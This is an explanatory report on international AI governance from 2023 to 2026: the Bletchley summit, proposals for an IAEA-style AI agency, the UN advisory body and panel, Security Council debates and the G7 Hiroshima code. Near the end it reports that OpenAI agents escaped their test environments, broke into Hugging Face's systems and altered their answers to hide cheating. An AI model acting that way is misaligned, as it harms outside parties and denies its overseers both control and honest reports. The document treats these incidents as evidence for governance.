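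Choosing the guests also made it easier for Britain to keep the summit to one subject. Blair and Hague had criticised the Secretary-General's AI proposals for being part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider plan that also covered matters such as internet access. They thought the Compact was the wrong place to agree on urgent safeguards and wanted Britain to push for a separate UN framework or treaty. But many countries care more about access to technology than about extreme risks from models they don't have, so a UN negotiation would probably have had to address access to win their support.

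Britain avoided a difficult negotiation by leaving most of the world out. Clifford counted 28 countries at the summit, so 165 of the UN's 193 members were absent. Britain also preferred participants who had already worked on frontier AI, which favoured countries rich enough to have done that work. In the week of the summit, LSE, a London university, published a commentary arguing that Sunak's approach would appeal to only a narrow set of countries, while China was already working with developing countries on AI governance.

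The government tried to hear from more people through online question sessions and four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. These let British academics and businesses contribute, but they could not replace a seat at the summit for a government in Africa or Latin America. Clifford acknowledged that the place of poorer countries came up repeatedly at Bletchley Park, especially because so few companies could afford to build the leading models.

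The format also made it hard for Britain to keep the influence it had gained. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits, and the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* concluded that British influence might already have peaked. When an MP asked whether the future meetings would still focus on safety, Clifford said Britain had proposed them on that basis and the hosts had accepted, but the hosts would make the decision.

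## What came of the proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA?

On 22 May 2023, two days before Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak in Downing Street, OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

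The proposal concerned superintelligence, which the three men defined as future systems far more capable than an AI that matches people. The agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed them. The three men wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

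Developers working below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and OpenAI thought the systems of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. It was therefore asking for strict international control of systems nobody had yet built, but not of ChatGPT. It suggested that companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and that individual countries could then put it into law.

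### What Guterres said on 12 June

Guterres took up the idea three weeks later, on the day Sunak spoke at London Tech Week. A reporter asked whether the UN should bring governments together to discuss AI. According to the UN transcript, he replied that he would support the summit a member state had already announced rather than compete with it. He planned to appoint a scientific advisory board within days and a high-level advisory body on AI after a UN summit in September.

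He then said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. When asked for details, he said that only member states could create such an agency, not the UN Secretariat. He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited".

Guterres's remarks fell short of a proposal, because he offered no design for an agency and did not ask governments to start negotiating one. In the same briefing he doubted that fixed rules could work for AI, because today's norms would probably be out of date tomorrow, and he preferred codes of conduct that people could keep revising. He did not explain how an inspectorate, which needs a reasonably stable standard to inspect against, would work with codes that kept changing.

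He also warned that possible future catastrophes "should not distract us from what's happening today in the digital world", where he saw people being killed and human rights and privacy violated. But in the same answer he spoke of the need to avoid creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

### How the IAEA works

A country that accepts the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards signs an agreement with the agency, declares its nuclear material and facilities, and keeps accounts of the material. Inspectors visit the facilities and measure the material to check the accounts. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. If a plant's accounts showed 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors found 90, the missing 10 would be alarming, because the agency treats 8 kilograms as potentially enough for a bomb.

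If the agency's governing board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. According to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN advisory body that Guterres promised in June, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. In return for accepting the checks, countries get help using nuclear technology in energy, medicine and agriculture.

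The IAEA cannot force its way into a country, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Quartz reports that North Korea, which joined the agency in 1974, left in 1994 and expelled its inspectors. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2019 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said the agency was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology.

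The system also treats countries unequally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain keep their nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards. An exact copy for AI might therefore exempt the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to cover.

### What would inspectors count?

In his speech to the Security Council in July, Guterres himself gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools could move around the world with very little trace, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

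The first two reasons make it very hard to account for finished models the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the plant's stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Once a developer has published the weights, no inspector can find every copy.

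Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that inspectors should look instead at how developers make the models. Training a frontier model requires many advanced chips, very large data centres and a lot of electricity. Belfield expected that, if trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, enough for a city of a million people.

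The supply of AI chips is also easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear equipment. Belfield found that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' control list, but many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies each.

An agency could combine several checks:

- **Chips:** each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check at random that it was where its owner said it was.
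- **Data centres:** operators would report how customers used their machines, and inspectors might visit to look for tampering.
- **Training runs:** developers would declare large runs in advance and assess their risks.
- **Models:** evaluators would test a model during and after training, before its developer released it.

One proposed check would detect undeclared training without exposing trade secrets. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor does not learn what it is computing.

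All this depends on dangerous capabilities continuing to require enormous amounts of compute, as Belfield acknowledged. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the slowest of the rates cited in *The Closing Window*, a training run that needed ten thousand chips would need only about 120 four years later, few enough to fit in a few server racks. Developers might also learn to spread a training run over many small sites.

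Inspection would still be useful, because new dangers would probably appear first in the largest training runs. It would give governments a few years' warning before smaller groups could repeat the work, but not permanent control. The IAEA analogy holds fairly well for producing new frontier models but poorly for existing ones. The UN advisory body's objection concerned use, since weapons based on AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

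### Why would anyone join?

States control much of the world's nuclear material and infrastructure, so a nuclear agreement between governments covers most of what matters, but private companies own the leading AI models. A government would first need a domestic law that let international inspectors into a company's data centre and protected trade secrets. Belfield therefore proposed starting with national regulation, which an international agency would later harmonise and check.

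Belfield suggested that the agency should police AI and also promote its benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Countries without large AI companies would join to get access to the technology. A separate agreement would stop countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

This could be a strong incentive for a country that wants to build data centres, but it is weaker for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design the leading chips. China already faces American export controls and might see the scheme as a way to make them permanent. For both, the main benefit would be assurance that the other was not secretly building something dangerous. That assurance would matter a lot if both governments fear the technology itself, but much less if each mainly fears that the other will develop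 it first.

Critics of the analogy also point out that countries broadly agreed on the nuclear danger when the IAEA began work in 1957, a dozen years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No comparable AI disaster had occurred. Belfield replied that the main powers already agreed that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests by AI safety institutes would provide more evidence. But governments would be persuaded by those tests only if they trusted the institutes that ran them.

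Belfield responded more convincingly to the charge that the IAEA had failed. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency. That growth took decades, whereas the companies Clifford was watching in 2023 expected much more powerful models within a year.

### Aviation and climate as models

By 18 July Guterres had widened the idea. According to the UN Security Council record, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and cited three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These organisations do different jobs, so a government could support his suggestion without accepting inspections.

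Industry and government experts write ICAO's safety standards, and national authorities apply them. Because countries trust the system, an airliner from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. A country that falls short risks losing access to other countries' airports. Belfield describes a similar 2023 proposal for AI, in which an international organisation would certify each country's regulation but leave national regulators to oversee companies.

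Governments would probably find aviation-style regulation easier to accept than foreign inspectors in their companies' data centres, and it would suit a privately owned industry. But aviation is a mature technology, and civil aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, while the same general-purpose AI model can serve a hospital or an army. A country can also turn away an unsafe airliner much more easily than it can stop its citizens from downloading an unsafe model.

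The IPCC requires the least of governments, because it reviews the science of climate change but sets no rules and inspects nothing. The UN advisory body later credited it with giving negotiators a common understanding of the problem, which made cooperation easier. But global emissions continued to rise for decades after the IPCC was created in 1988. Its major assessments also take years to write, and in that time companies may replace the AI models that a report describes.

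### Why the advisory body decided against an agency

Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak gave his speech on AI risks ahead of the Bletchley summit. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* web page lists 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity. They included Mira Murati of OpenAI, James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the body, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Yi Zeng, who had signed the pause letter and briefed the Security Council in July, was one of the Chinese members.

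The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December. The report set out seven functions for AI governance and suggested tasks for "a potential institution", according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). eTrade for all's *Interim Report* says these include monitoring risks, coordinating emergency responses and developing binding accountability norms. An agency with real powers could have carried out all three.

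The advisory body's final report, published in September 2024, did not recommend such an agency. Its members wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". They also found that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year, so they chose seven lighter measures: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and shared resources, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

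Cost and political feasibility influenced this decision, as did the members' view of the danger. They warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late, and they named developments that could justify a stronger institution. These included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

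Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a member of the advisory body, said of a possible later agency that the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that" (ABC News, *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*).

Another reason for starting with a panel and a dialogue was that most countries had no part in existing efforts. According to a United Nations press release (2024), 118 countries were outside the main international AI initiatives. A panel and a dialogue could include them immediately, whereas an inspectorate would mainly have concerned the few countries with large AI companies.

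### What the General Assembly created

The General Assembly had already begun adopting resolutions on AI. The United States sponsored the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, in March 2024, and China sponsored the second, on helping countries build their AI capabilities, in July. In September the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future. By December it was about to consider a third resolution, on military AI, according to UN Geneva (2024).

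The resolutions did not create an agency or bind any developer. But the Compact committed member states to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, two of the advisory body's seven proposals, and the Assembly set them up in August 2025. According to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*, the panel writes an annual report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and the dialogue lets governments compare practices, make their rules more compatible and share lessons from serious incidents.

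The UN had therefore adopted the least demanding of the three models Guterres named in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles the IPCC, though its forty members serve as individual experts. Guterres said in September 2025, in remarks published by the United Nations, that it would be "the world's early-warning system". The panel can assess research, but it cannot demand access to an unreleased model or inspect a data centre.

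The Assembly confirmed the panel's members in February 2026. Guterres said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). In June the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either acting alone or in the hands of malicious people, as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports. The warning covers loss of control and misuse, the two risks Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit, and comes close to the advisory body's first condition for considering a stronger institution.

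The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In his opening speech, Guterres drew three warnings from the panel's report: AI was moving too fast for existing institutions, a few companies and countries held most of the power, and AI-generated lies could persuade people as effectively as the truth (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. The advisory body had recommended a dialogue twice a year, but the next session will be in New York in 2027.

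The dialogue has reached many more countries than the Bletchley Park summit did. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion of AI before. This broad participation gives the dialogue's conclusions more legitimacy than any invitation-only summit could have, though it gives no one the power to enforce them.

### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments for something closer to regulation. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news service report republished by allAfrica, quotes him asking them only to "begin discussions". He may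 have meant that the talks should start immediately and finish within a year. That would be very quick, since the General Assembly took eleven months after adopting the Compact just to set up the panel and the dialogue.

The framework would include common approaches to testing, safety standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. OpenAI had wanted its IAEA for AI to do several of these things. Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. But his list did not cover who would evaluate the models or what would happen to a company that refused.

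Other speakers in Bridgetown suggested ways to pressure companies without creating an inspectorate. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to agree to the safety principles of the Paris Call, a recent declaration, to gain access to markets. Countries enforce ICAO's standards in a similar way. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency. A small country could write that right into a contract if the seller agreed.

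The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He now cited nuclear energy as an example of accountability rather than as a model for a new agency.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Agreement on who should oversee AI companies is much harder to find. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the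 end of December, so his successor will have to pursue any negotiations on independent oversight.

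## What did states say in the Security Council's first debate on AI?

Guterres described his three models for an AI agency to the Security Council on 18 July 2023. All fifteen members then gave their views on AI. Thirteen talked about disinformation, but only Mozambique and Ecuador clearly raised the possibility that AI itself might be an existential danger.

### Britain's month as president

Council members take turns presiding for a month, and Britain's turn came in July, seven weeks after the extinction statement. The president plans the month's meetings and usually chooses a few subjects itself. Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, announced the debate at the start of the month (United Nations, *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*). Her deputy, James Kariuki, said Britain wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI"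 (PassBlue, *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023).

Britain put the meeting under the heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough to cover almost any threat. According to the UN Security Council record, members adopted the agenda without objection. Russia doubted that the subject belonged in the Council, but it could not have vetoed the agenda.

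The Council had already held formal meetings on cybersecurity, technology in peacekeeping, and technology and security (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence: High-level Briefing*, 2023). AI had come up in some of them, but only as part of a wider subject.

Britain explained its reasons in a concept note, a short paper that a president circulates to guide the discussion. In the note, part of *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Woodward (2023) wrote that many leading experts had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity. She also described "AI frontier risks", including biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction.

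The note gave at least as much space to the benefits, such as monitoring ceasefires, clearing mines and forecasting where people will flee. It ended with three questions for members: how to promote safe AI while seizing its opportunities for development, how the UN could use AI in its peace work, and how the Council could prevent AI from making conflicts worse. These questions didn't require diplomats to consider extinction, and most answered without doing so.

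Britain did not ask the Council to decide anything. Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast*, published on 2 July, said "No outcome is anticipated". The expected speakers then, besides Guterres, were Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 14 July Britain had announced Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead.

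### The three briefings

Most of Guterres's speech concerned harms that AI was already causing or that people might deliberately use it to cause. He then told members that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that governments would fail present and future generations if they did not act. Guterres (2023), *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, also gives a legal reason for the UN to take up the subject. The UN Charter speaks of protecting succeeding generations, which he read as a mandate to deal with long-term global risks.

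His detailed proposals were mostly about weapons and terrorism. He wanted governments to agree on rules for military AI, strengthen oversight of AI in counter-terrorism, and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. He also called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control. None of these would stop a private company from training a dangerous general-purpose model, though the new UN agency he favoured might, depending on the powers governments gave it.

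Clark began by saying that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to the private sector, an unusual message from a company co-founder. He saw two main sources of danger. The first was misuse, because a system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. The second was unpredictability. He compared developers to people building engines without understanding combustion, so a model might have faults that nobody noticed until people were using it.

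He asked members to think of AI as a kind of human labour that anyone could buy and that kept getting cheaper and more capable. He argued that societies should test AI systems, just as they test people before letting them work in emergency services or the military. Without reliable tests, he said, governments could not hold developers accountable, and companies would always know more than the officials who dealt with them.

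Almost any government could accept this advice. Clark did not mention extinction, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement about it in May. Clark may have judged that testing was easier to agree on, and tests would be useful whether or not the worst fears were justified.

Yi Zeng, speaking in a personal capacity, gave the bleakest briefing. He said existing AI processed information without real understanding, so people should never trust it with life-and-death decisions or negotiations between countries. He also said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In the near term, AI might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death meant. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and finding one might take decades.

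The two parts of his argument are compatible, since a system can cause harm without understanding it. He was vaguer about how exploiting human weaknesses would kill everyone. He made the modest practical suggestion that the Council consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security. None of the fifteen members took it up in the debate.

### How the members divided

The table classifies each member's statement in the verbatim record. "In passing" means the speaker alluded to harm on a vast scale without developing the point. "Weapons" means weapons of mass destruction, and "development" covers the UN's development goals, growth in poorer countries and their access to AI.

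| Member | Catastrophic risk | Weapons | Disinformation | Development | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | In passing | Yes | Yes | No | National and international safeguards, with a role for the Council |
| Brazil | In passing | Yes | No | No | General Assembly |
| China | Loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | UN as coordinator, with all countries taking part |
| Ecuador | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Binding international framework, no body named |
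| France | No | No | Yes | Yes | UN, alongside European rules |
| Gabon | No | No | Yes | Yes | UN |
| Ghana | In passing | No | Yes | Yes | The whole UN membership |
| Japan | No | No | Yes | No | UN and the G7's Hiroshima process |
| Malta | No | No | Yes | Yes | Global agreement, with the Council watching for threats |
| Mozambique | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | A treaty if credible evidence of existential risk appears |
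| Russia | No | No | Yes | Yes | Specialised UN groups and national regulators |
| Switzerland | No | No | Yes | No | The Council, guided by the General Assembly on law |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes | Yes | Common rules among UN members |
| United Kingdom | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own summit and existing bodies |
| United States | No | No | Yes | Yes | The Council and other UN bodies |

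Some of these judgements are close calls, and a stricter reader might leave out Albania and Ghana. Albania's ambassador mentioned risks to civilisation but attributed the warning to people who were "more alarmist". Ghana's ambassador spoke of technologies that could unleash disaster on a global scale, mainly with weapons in mind. A more generous reader might count China in full.

Disinformation probably came up so often because the Council was already dealing with it. France's ambassador cited disinformation campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali and those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. Britain's concept note cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work. The Council had no comparable experience with a civilian AI system that its developer could not control.

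Even Britain's statement was restrained. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, warned that AI could help states and others obtain weapons of mass destruction, and spoke once of "risks to humanity". He did not mention extinction or loss of control, though he drew members' attention to the autumn summit.

### A treaty, a pause button and a warning about the venue

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that some models had abilities their creators could not understand or control, and that this could lead to catastrophe. If credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, he wanted governments to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI. He did not say who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough. He also said that AI models were already programming themselves in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was not true in 2023.

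Ecuador wanted prompt action, and its ambassador called for a legally binding framework. He asked how people could make sure AI would serve them rather than destroy them, and compared this question with the one that faced scientists in the early atomic age.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted people to be able to press a "pause button at critical moments" and to prevent risks beyond human control. He seems to have meant a way to stop a system that was going wrong, rather than the general halt to development that the open letter had demanded in March. He also wanted to test AI systems throughout their life cycle and to make leading companies say who was responsible for them, a position close to Clark's.

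But Zhang also wanted each country to set rules that suited its own conditions. He accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and deliberately obstructing the technological progress of others. He did not name the United States, which was restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, focused on misinformation, bias, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses. He said no UN member should use AI to censor or repress people, which many listeners would have taken as a reference to China. He recommended voluntary measures, including guidelines for companies and a proposed declaration that militaries should keep AI accountable to a human chain of command. His statement is weak evidence of how seriously Washington took catastrophic risk, since the White House had already met the heads of the leading companies,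 and it obtained safety commitments from seven of those companies that same month.

Brazil objected to the venue. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out an opening paragraph that he said ChatGPT had written, then argued that it would be "premature" to see AI mainly as a matter of peace and security. He said that AI, unlike earlier technologies with military uses, had developed mostly in civilian life, where he expected its greatest effects. He preferred the General Assembly, and Ghana took a similar view.

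Brazil took the danger seriously. França Danese warned sternly about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction, citing reports that computers could devise new poisons within hours and design new pathogens. He also wanted the Council to be ready to respond to incidents. But countries outside the Council have no vote on how it responds, so many governments had good reason to want the long-term rules made elsewhere.

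Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said Britain's note contained no concrete arguments linking AI to international peace and security. He thought experts would need years to determine the risks, and that existing groups on autonomous weapons and information security should do that work. Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, so it in effect rejected the agency Guterres had proposed.

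Polyanskiy had also asked a chatbot whether AI threatened peace, and he read out the answer to support his case. The answer better supported the opposite case, because it listed powerful cyberweapons, weapons that might use force without human involvement, and disinformation that could worsen political tensions.

### What the debate produced

The members adopted no resolution or agreed statement and created no working group. None explicitly endorsed a new UN agency in their statements, although Guterres had said that some countries were calling for one. Russia openly opposed the idea, while China said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study.

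The meeting put the warnings in the Council's official record. It also set a precedent that made it easier for later Council presidents to raise the subject again, and presidents from three other countries soon did.

### The Council's later meetings

The United States held the second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. It covered opportunities and risks, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Envoy's *Security Council Confronts AI* counts South Korea's open debate of 24 September 2025 as the third.

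At the Korean meeting, the Council heard from Bengio and from Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University (Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, warned that the world was about to be flooded with "super-powerful AI", according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members were mainly concerned about military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules. They disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country.

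Members found it hard to agree on a common text. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*), but it represented only those four countries. The following September the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that negotiations were tense, partly because of new language about technology.

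Catastrophic risk became the main subject of a Council meeting on 23 September 2026, when France held the presidency. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibilities because it was making dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. In its 2023 statement, France had raised only the cyber threat.

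By then members had actual incidents to discuss. In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Council alongside Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic.

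Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and had altered their answers to hide their cheating. These incidents are far from a catastrophe, but they are much stronger evidence of the problem than the analogies Clark had to rely on in 2023. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), the meeting took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves. Gonçalves had prematurely said they already did.

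The company heads were blunter than Clark had been. Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to check what frontier models could do. Altman asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

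Ed Miliband, by then Britain's foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency the following year.

The United States had moved in the other direction. In 2023 DeLaurentis welcomed further Council discussions about when and how to act against the misuse of AI. Now Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said worries about control were no reason to pause development. China again called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

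Russia's position had changed less. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should decide on the controls for itself (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua). A binding decision would therefore have faced opposition from at least two permanent members. Borenstein and Peltz mention no decision in their account of the meeting.

Two months later, on 24 November, the Council returned to AI in warfare at a meeting on drones, disinformation and conflict resolution. Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues. In 2023 he had asked governments to conclude a treaty against such weapons by the end of 2026.

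## What does the G7's Hiroshima code ask of AI developers?

The G7 began its work on AI two months before the Security Council's debate. Under Japan's presidency, the group's digital ministers discussed generative AI in Takasaki at the end of April, less than three weeks after Altman's visit to Kishida. At their Hiroshima summit on 20 May, the leaders told those ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and hold discussions by the end of the year.

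*Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, by two Japanese officials (Teramura and Iida, 2025), reproduces the G7 leaders' instructions. The leaders saw a need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI". Their five suggested topics covered governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, disinformation and foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use, but not weapons, loss of control or extinction.

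### From copyright to advanced systems

The G7 set up a working group on 30 May, the day the extinction statement appeared, and the group first met the next day. In June Japan sent the members a questionnaire about generative AI, and the OECD analysed the answers. Every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named intellectual property violations and threats to privacy, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), an article from the Japanese institute JIPDEC. Hundreds of researchers and executives had just compared AI with nuclear war, but most G7 governments were still focused on these other risks. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

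The digital ministers met online on 7 September and endorsed the OECD's report. In their statement (G7, 2023), they repeated the report's main concerns: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. But they now referred to "advanced AI systems", particularly foundation models and generative AI, and focused on the organisations that develop them. Because the technology was improving so quickly, they called a code of conduct for those organisations one of the most urgent priorities for global society.

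The ministers also published ten draft principles, which called for safety measures before release, public reports on what models can do, and watermarks on AI-generated content, among other things. The principles did not mention weapons or cover copyright. Copyright was one of the concerns that had started the process, and the ministers promised to keep considering it. In October, the G7 addressed copyright by adding an eleventh item on personal data and intellectual property.

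### The White House commitments

Some of the September principles closely resemble promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made at the White House on 21 July. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test AI systems before release, and to share information about managing risks, according to IAPP's *Companies voluntarily commit to safe, transparent AI development* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) adds that they promised to treat model weights as core intellectual property, develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on their systems' abilities and limitations.

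Those reports were to include safety evaluations, even of dangerous capabilities, as long as the companies could publish them responsibly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes the companies' promise to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The same words appear in the G7's draft principles seven weeks later and in the final code.

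The Biden administration had said it was consulting allies about the commitments and working towards an international framework. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, later wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July commitments and extended them beyond the United States.

The G7 wrote its code for any organisation that might choose to endorse it. This widened the code's reach but left no company clearly answerable for following it. The White House, by contrast, had obtained promises from named companies, so anyone could ask whether Meta or Google had kept theirs.

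### The eleven actions

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and contains eleven actions. G7 leaders welcomed it on 30 October 2023, the same day that Biden signed his executive order on AI and two days before the Bletchley Park summit.

Under the first action, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks. They should test systems in secure environments at several stages, especially before release, using independent outside testers as well as their own. One recommended method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. Developers should also keep records of their data, processes and decisions to help them trace faults.

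Under the sixth action, developers should protect model weights from hackers and from their own employees, for example by limiting who can access the weights of an unreleased model. Under the eleventh, they should manage the quality of training data to reduce bias. They should also stop systems from revealing confidential information, and respect privacy and copyright.

**After release.** Under the second action, developers should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and fix what they find. The G7 suggested rewarding outsiders who report problems. Under the fourth, developers should tell governments, researchers and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, while protecting intellectual property.

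Three of the code's actions concern what developers tell the public. The third action asks them to publish a report on every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, the system's important limitations and the results of red-teaming. The fifth asks them to publish their policies for managing risk. Under the seventh, they should use watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content. A watermark should identify the system that made the content but need not identify the user.

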